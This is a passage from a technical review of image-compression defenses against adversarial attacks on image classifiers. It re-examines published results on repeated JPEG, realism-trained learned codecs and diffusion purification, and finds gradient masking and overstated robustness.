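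The differentiable codec may have hidden the problem. An attacker facing ordinary JPEG software would have needed a substitute gradient from the first pass, but the defense used Kornia's differentiable approximation, so there was no obvious need for one. The April experiments included neither straight-through BPDA, which had been public for seven years, nor an attacker who computes gradients through fewer passes than the defender applies.

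## From August 2025: attacks through fewer passes, and codecs that are harder to attack

Four months after the April tests, Räber and colleagues took back most of their claims about repeated JPEG compression. *Keep It Real*, posted on 7 August 2025 and revised that November, is mainly about why some learned codecs are harder to attack than others. The experiment on repeated passes is in its appendix.

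### Computing the gradient through fewer passes

In April the attacker computed gradients through exactly as many passes as the defender applied. The new attack drops that rule. Against a defender who compresses every picture fifty times, it goes as follows:

1. Build a shorter version of the defended system, with the same classifier and codec but only one pass.
2. Run PGD against the shorter version, within the usual budget.
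3. Give the resulting picture to the real system, which compresses it fifty times and then classifies it.

The attack uses $M$ passes and the defense uses $N$, and $g^M$ denotes $M$ passes in a row. The attacker looks for a picture $x'$ within the budget that makes the loss $J(g^M(x'), y)$ large, and succeeds if $f(g^N(x')) \neq y$.

This attacker knows no more than the one in April but leaves out most of the passes. Leaving them out works if the classifier responds similarly to $g^M(x')$ and $g^N(x')$. It does for JPEG at a fixed quality, because a second pass hardly changes the output of the first.

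Athalye and colleagues had advised keeping the real defense in the forward direction and simplifying only the gradient. Räber and colleagues say they attacked the shorter defense, so they apparently shortened the forward direction as well as the gradient. This should make little difference for JPEG.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each column is a defense and each row is an attack. The defender and the attacker use the same JPEG codec throughout.

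| Accuracy (%) | No defense | 1 defense pass | 10 defense passes | 50 defense passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| 1 attack pass | – | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 5 attack passes | – | – | 43.2 | 43.6 |
| 10 attack passes | – | – | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| 25 attack passes | 78.9 | 68.1 | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| 50 attack passes | – | – | – | 67.9 |

When the defense used fifty passes, an attack through all fifty lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 points, while an attack through one pass lowered it by almost 63.

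Accuracy barely changes across a row, as the number of defense passes increases. Five attack passes leave about 43% accuracy whether the defender applies ten passes or fifty, and ten attack passes leave about 59%. Accuracy rises down a column, with every pass the attacker adds. The April tests raised both numbers together, so they couldn't show which one affected accuracy.

Repeated compression raised accuracy under the one-pass attack slightly, from 5.5% to 7.1%, but lowered clean accuracy by the same 1.6 points, from 71.5% to 69.9%. Every figure in the original table is a multiple of 0.02%, which is consistent with a test on 5,000 pictures. If that was the test size, the gain amounts to 80 more pictures classified correctly.

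### A control experiment

The row for 25 attack passes is a control. If repeated compression had been removing a harmful perturbation, that perturbation should substantially lower accuracy when there is no compression. But it lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy only from 80.6% to 78.9%. Ordinary PGD at this budget had reduced an undefended ResNet50's accuracy to about 4% on Imagenette, a much easier task.

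The perturbations computed through 25 passes lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points, whether the defender applied no passes, one, or fifty, so they contained hardly anything harmful for a codec to remove. Testing them only on an undefended network would not have been enough to show this, because a perturbation fitted to JPEG needn't work without JPEG. Shin and Song's attack through quality 50, for instance, was much weaker against their undefended network than an attack that ignored JPEG, but it was very effective against the codec it was fitted to.

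### What this settles about JPEG

For about 93% of the test pictures, the fifty-pass system either already gave a wrong label or had an adversarial picture within 8/255, so its true robust accuracy on this test is at most 7.1%. The attack through fifty passes had the same budget but missed nearly all of these pictures, which is gradient masking by definition, whatever the reason the gradient fails. Measured accuracy rises steadily as the attack goes through more passes, which is consistent with a gradient that gets worse at every rounding step.

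The 7.1% figure is probably still too high. It seems to come from PGD with ten steps, the paper's default. Against a single JPEG pass at the same budget, Räber and colleagues got accuracy down to 0.02% with 400 steps of PGD, and nearly as low with a trained substitute for the codec. They don't report either attack against repeated passes. They also don't report straight-through BPDA with all fifty passes in the forward direction, or any gradient-free attack. Leaving these attacks out doesn't weaken the case against repeated JPEG, because they could only lower the 7.1%.

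It is less certain how far the result extends to the other April experiments. The 98% accuracy after ten passes came from Imagenette, and the slow rise still under way at fifty passes came from JPEG at quality 95. The new table covers ImageNet, apparently at quality 25. Attacking through fewer passes should also work on Imagenette, because the codec is the same. JPEG at quality 95 takes longer to settle, but it also removes less of the perturbation. The attack may work less well against the repeated HiFiC and ELIC tested in April, because those codecs keep changing the picture and one pass is a poorer stand-in for seven. The paper gives no fewer-passes results for either codec.

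### Realism

*Keep It Real* proposes that a codec resists attack when its outputs look like natural photographs. This property, called realism, differs from closeness to the original. Closeness is measured by distortion, the average distance $\Delta$ between a picture $x$ and its decompressed version $\hat{x}$:

$$\mathcal{D} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x, \hat{x})\right]$$

Realism compares whole distributions. With $p_X$ for the distribution of natural pictures, $p_{\hat{X}}$ for the distribution of the codec's outputs, and $d$ for a measure of how far apart two distributions are,

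$$\mathcal{R} = -d(p_{\hat{X}}, p_X)$$

Realism is highest, at zero, when the two distributions match. A codec that replaced every picture with a randomly chosen photograph would have perfect realism but high distortion. Slightly blurring every picture might keep distortion low, but it would reduce realism because a collection of the outputs would be easy to tell from a collection of photographs. Researchers usually estimate realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from the two collections.

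Developers can train a codec for both properties at once by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda \mathcal{D} - \beta \mathcal{R}$$

where the rate term counts bits, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the weight of distortion and realism. Beyond a certain point the two conflict. If the codec has discarded the exact texture of a tree, the output with the lowest distortion is a blur, while a realistic output needs leaves, and the decoder has to invent them.

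Räber and colleagues think realism helps because it keeps the picture close to the kind of image the classifier was trained on, and because the invented detail covers up what remains of the perturbation.

They tested the idea on codecs that come in a more and a less realistic form. Hyperprior is a learned codec from 2018 trained for low distortion, and HiFiC adds training for realism to a similar design. MRIC and CRDR are better suited to the question because each is a single network whose realism can be adjusted with $\beta$. For CRDR, they used $\beta = 0$ as the low setting and $\beta = 5.12$ as the high one, both at its lowest quality.

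### Attacks on a single pass

The next table gives ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet with one pass through each codec and an attack budget of 4/255. The third column is for PGD on the classifier alone, and the fourth is for PGD with gradients through the codec. The last two are for BPDA attacks, which substitute either the identity function or a trained U-Net for the codec.

| Codec | Clean (%) | Codec ignored (%) | Through codec (%) | Straight-through (%) | U-Net (%) |
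|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 |
| ELIC 0016 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| HiFiC low | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |

Hyperprior is an example of gradient masking in a single pass. PGD through the codec did not lower accuracy, while an attack computed without the codec lowered it by 30 points and the U-Net attack removed nearly all of it. Räber and colleagues then replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise, which worked about as well as the real gradient. After 400 steps, accuracy was 79.2% with noise and 78.9% with the real gradient. They don't identify the cause, but a rounding step that passes back a gradient of zero would produce the same pattern.

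The researchers trained the U-Net for 20 epochs to reproduce the codec's outputs on the test pictures, with and without added noise. According to the paper's settings, the U-Net attack took 100 steps while PGD and the straight-through version took ten, so some of its advantage over them may come from the extra steps. In the published figures for ViT, the straight-through version is ahead with most codecs. This may be a labeling error, since the text names the U-Net as one of the two best attacks.

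The straight-through attack did much worse against high-realism CRDR than against JPEG. We would expect this if CRDR changes the picture more. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a similar contrast between diffusion models, which make larger structured changes to clean pictures, and JPEG or simple blurs, which leave them nearly unchanged.

They also attacked the codec instead of the classifier, looking for perturbations that make the codec's output as different as possible from its input. This attack was among the weakest on every codec. For example, high-realism CRDR kept 55.7% under it, compared with 35.9% under PGD through the codec.

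Increasing realism within a single codec clearly helped. Accuracy under the most effective attack on each codec rose from 16.3% to 34.5% for CRDR and from 26.7% to 39.0% for MRIC. In a test that varied the realism setting $\beta$ in smaller steps, accuracy under attack rose with every increase. An intermediate level of distortion worked best, because too little preserves the perturbation and too much destroys the picture.

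Comparisons between codecs support the theory less well. At 4/255, HiFiC, which was trained for realism, kept 11.8% under the most effective attack against it. ELIC, which was not trained for realism, kept 16.4%, and the low-realism versions of CRDR and MRIC also did better than HiFiC. At 8/255, HiFiC was slightly ahead of ELIC, with 6.7% against 5.0%. So realism can't be the only factor that matters, and it may not be the main one.

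Comparing Hyperprior with HiFiC, which the paper counts among its evidence, doesn't isolate the effect of realism either. Hyperprior ran at a setting so mild that it barely reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images and removed little of the perturbation, even when the attack didn't account for the defense. HiFiC ran at its strongest compression. The two differ at least as much in how much information they discard as in how natural their outputs look.

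### CRDR under longer attacks

Most of those figures come from PGD with ten steps. On 5,000 pictures, Räber and colleagues also let PGD through CRDR run for longer.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 (%) | High realism, 4/255 (%) | Low realism, 8/255 (%) | High realism, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2 | 36.1 | 8.6 | 24.4 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 23.3 | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 20.8 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
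| 200 | 7.7 | 19.9 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Extending the attack beyond ten PGD steps cut high-realism CRDR's accuracy by almost half at 4/255, from 34.5% to 19.2%, and by nearly three quarters at 8/255. The paper's main comparison uses the ten-step results for CRDR, so it considerably overstates CRDR's robustness.

High realism kept its advantage under the longer attack, but the advantage shrank. The accuracy gap between high and low realism fell from 20 points to 12 at 4/255, and from 16 points to 5 at 8/255. Only part of the remaining gap comes from the difference in clean accuracy, which is 62.0% at high realism and 46.1% at low. After 400 steps at 4/255, the classifier retained 31% of its clean accuracy at high realism and 17% at low.

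*Keep It Real* states in its abstract that the resistance of realistic codecs "is not due to gradient masking". It bases this on tests with larger budgets. At 16/255 and 400 steps, Hyperprior stayed accurate but CRDR's accuracy fell to 1.3%. This shows that CRDR's gradients are useful to an attacker, but not that the accuracy measured at smaller budgets is real. A defense can mask its gradients only partly, and with ten steps, the accuracy measured at 4/255 was at least 17 points too high.

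Other results in the paper also point to partial masking. Räber and colleagues measured how bumpy the loss is around attacked images, because a smooth surface is easier for PGD to climb. The standard deviation was 0.05 for the bare classifier, 0.33 with low-realism CRDR and 0.32 with high-realism CRDR. The surface was therefore about six times as rough with either setting as without a codec, though they reasonably conclude that realism doesn't make it rougher.

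Another attack is much like the one through fewer passes. The defender runs CRDR at $\beta = 5.12$, and the attacker computes gradients through the same codec at a different $\beta$. With ten steps at 8/255, ResNet50's accuracy was 24.3% when the attacker used the defender's own setting and 21.2% when the attacker used $\beta = 0.64$. As with repeated JPEG, the attacker did better with a simplified copy of the defense than with the defense itself, though by a much smaller margin. The paper reports no version of this attack with 400 steps.

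Still, the true gradient remained effective for attacking CRDR. With 100 steps each at 8/255, PGD through high-realism CRDR left 8.9% accuracy and the U-Net attack left 26.6%, whereas the U-Net attack was the stronger of the two against Hyperprior. On this evidence CRDR has some real robustness at small budgets, with accuracy of at most about 19% at 4/255 after 400 steps, compared with 0.26% for one JPEG pass. It is hard to guess how much a better attack would lower the 19%, because accuracy had almost stopped falling by then but all the attacks followed the same kind of gradient.

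Räber and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat their experiments with different random seeds. This hardly matters for gaps of 10 points or more on thousands of pictures, but it matters more for the 3 points gained by changing $\beta$. They also left out codecs based on diffusion models, because attacking them would have taken too much computing time. These are the most realistic codecs, so the theory's most important test is still missing.

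### Repeating CRDR

Räber and colleagues also tested repeated CRDR at 8/255, varying the number of defense and attack passes, and published the results as a heat map. The strongest defense combined several passes with coarse compression and high realism. They say repetition brought modest gains, which appeared under the weaker attacks.

The most effective attack on that defense again used fewer passes than the defender, and attacks with the same number of passes did worse. They take this as a sign that CRDR "still exhibits some gradient masking", which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

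These gains need more support before anyone could rely on them. If the heat map comes from ten-step PGD, as most of the paper's results do, a longer attack could easily erase a modest improvement, since ten steps left a single pass with 24.4% accuracy and 400 steps left 6.5%. Some benefit is more plausible than with JPEG, though, because learned codecs usually keep changing the picture, so a perturbation fitted to one pass has to survive further changes on the next. A longer attack that tried every number of passes from one up to the defender's own would show whether the gains hold.

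A second compression has also been tested on backdoors, where the attacker tampers with training pictures so that the network learns to respond to a hidden pattern. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) applied JPEG to traffic-sign pictures that had already been compressed once. One attack, designed for compressed pictures, worked on 100% of them before the second compression. Afterwards it worked on 97% at quality 90, 89% at quality 75 and 73% at quality 50. At quality 50, accuracy on harmless pictures also fell from 99% to 90%. Another attack's success rate fell from 89% to 18% at quality 75. A backdoor is a different threat because the network has been trained to respond to the pattern, but here too the attack designed for compression mostly survived a second round.

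### Adding CRDR to a robust classifier

Codecs are easy to add, so a defender might put one in front of a classifier that is already robust. Räber and colleagues tried this with 11 adversarially trained ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They set the CRDR codec to high quality and high realism, and used PGD to attack the codec and classifier as one system.

Accuracy fell for all 11 models, both without an attack and at every attack budget. The losses were 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean pictures, 3.9 to 6.0 points at 4/255 and 5.1 to 7.8 points at 8/255. The researchers suggest that the codec may discard features the robust models rely on, or that these models have become too specialized in clean ImageNet pictures and pictures with PGD noise, but they didn't test either explanation.

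The results caption calls the defense "iterative CRDR", but the text mentions only applying CRDR and doesn't give the number of passes, so the experiment can't count as evidence about repetition.

A defender who can choose the classifier gains much more robustness from adversarial training than from any codec in these tests. Without CRDR, the 11 RobustBench models kept between 58% and 71% accuracy at 4/255 and between 39% and 51% at 8/255. An ordinary ResNet50 behind high-realism CRDR kept 36% at 4/255 and 24% at 8/255 under ten steps of PGD, and 19% and 6% under 400 steps. The RobustBench models would probably lose some accuracy to a longer attack too, but they start with much higher accuracy, and most of them also classify more clean images correctly than the CRDR system does.

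### Diffusion purification

Purification with diffusion models also yields natural-looking pictures. Räber and colleagues compare CRDR's 35.9% at 4/255 with 42.2% for a diffusion defense by Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim (2023) and 38.7% for an earlier one, and call the robustness comparable. However, they took the diffusion figures from Lee and Kim, who used a different attack, and CRDR's figure falls to 19.2% with more steps. CRDR is clearly much faster than the diffusion defenses.

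They also ran their own attack on a weakened form of Lee and Kim's defense, with nine diffusion steps, few enough to compute gradients through the whole defense. The attack used EOT and 100 PGD steps at 8/255, on 64 pictures that the system had labeled correctly before the attack. Accuracy on these pictures averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack, or 19.9% after multiplying by the system's clean accuracy of 70.7%.

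They describe this as only slightly above high-realism CRDR. In their table, however, CRDR's figure is 8.9% after 100 steps at that budget, less than half as much. But a diffusion model gives different outputs for the same picture, so an attacker may try again. Only 14.1% of the 64 pictures were never misclassified during the attack, which is about 10% after the same adjustment. With so few pictures, the two defenses can't be ranked.

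The U-Net attack, which worked well against Hyperprior, failed here. Accuracy was 69% at 8/255 on 100 pictures, compared with 68% without an attack, probably because one fixed network can't reproduce a process whose output keeps varying. That experiment took about 2,000 graphics-card hours. The PGD attack processed only 16 pictures a day on each A100, a data-center graphics card, so 5,000 pictures would take one card most of a year. When a defense takes this much computing to attack, people can overestimate it for a long time.

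Other researchers have argued that diffusion purification did that. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all random draws, as EOT does, makes tests ineffective, and that scoring each picture only once understates the danger from an attacker who resubmits it. Kassis reports in *DiffBreak* that correcting errors in how earlier attacks computed the gradient lowers robustness considerably, and that smooth, low-frequency perturbations break the defense completely.

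Diffusion models produce some of the most natural-looking pictures of any method, but that alone has not made them safe from attack. This bears on the hope, expressed in *Keep It Real*, that a codec with perfect realism would be an ideal defense. If an adversarial picture of a washer comes out of the codec as a perfectly natural photograph of a hamster, the output has perfect realism, but the classifier will still label it a hamster.

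### Perturbations added after compression

All these defenses assume that the codec runs after the attack. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite order, in which the attacker perturbs a picture that has already been compressed and decompressed, and the classifier receives the result without further processing. They argue that compression makes such attacks more effective by moving the picture closer to the classifier's decision boundary.

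On ImageNet, PGD left ResNet50 with 9.7% accuracy when the attack started from the original pictures and 1.0% when it started from JPEG versions. With FGSM, the figures were 52.5% and 32.6%. The paper says the budgets were identical, but its default settings for PGD are a budget of 2/255 and five steps on the originals, and about 5/255 and ten steps on the compressed pictures. The default FGSM budget is also twice as large on compressed pictures. If the ImageNet tests used these defaults, the larger budgets could explain most of the difference.

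The paper does vary the budget for both orders together on the small images of CIFAR-100, where the effect is much weaker. At a budget of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM left 42.1% accuracy without compression and 38.2% with it. At 0.08, the figures were 4.5% and 3.8%. In the main CIFAR-100 results, PGD after JPEG was weaker than plain PGD against both ResNets listed, leaving 4.7% accuracy instead of 0.01% with ResNet-18.

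The clearest support comes from tests of six adversarially trained models on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Their accuracy was 4.5 to 8.2 points lower when images were JPEG-compressed before the PGD attack than under PGD alone. Even in these tests, the final image differs from the original by both the JPEG loss and the perturbation, so the total change can exceed the nominal 8/255 budget.

None of this prevents a defender from recovering some accuracy by compressing last. When Evans and colleagues reversed the order and applied JPEG after FGSM, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 23.4% to 45.9%. Dziugaite and colleagues saw the same partial recovery in 2016 with an attacker who ignored JPEG.

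In one measurement that does concern the defender's situation, they took 100 correctly classified pictures, moved each a short way along the loss gradient and along a random direction, compressed the results with JPEG, and counted how many were still classified correctly. The share fell steadily as they lowered the JPEG quality from 95 to 10. Strong compression may undo a given perturbation, but it also lowers the classifier's confidence, so an attacker who plans for the codec may need a smaller perturbation.
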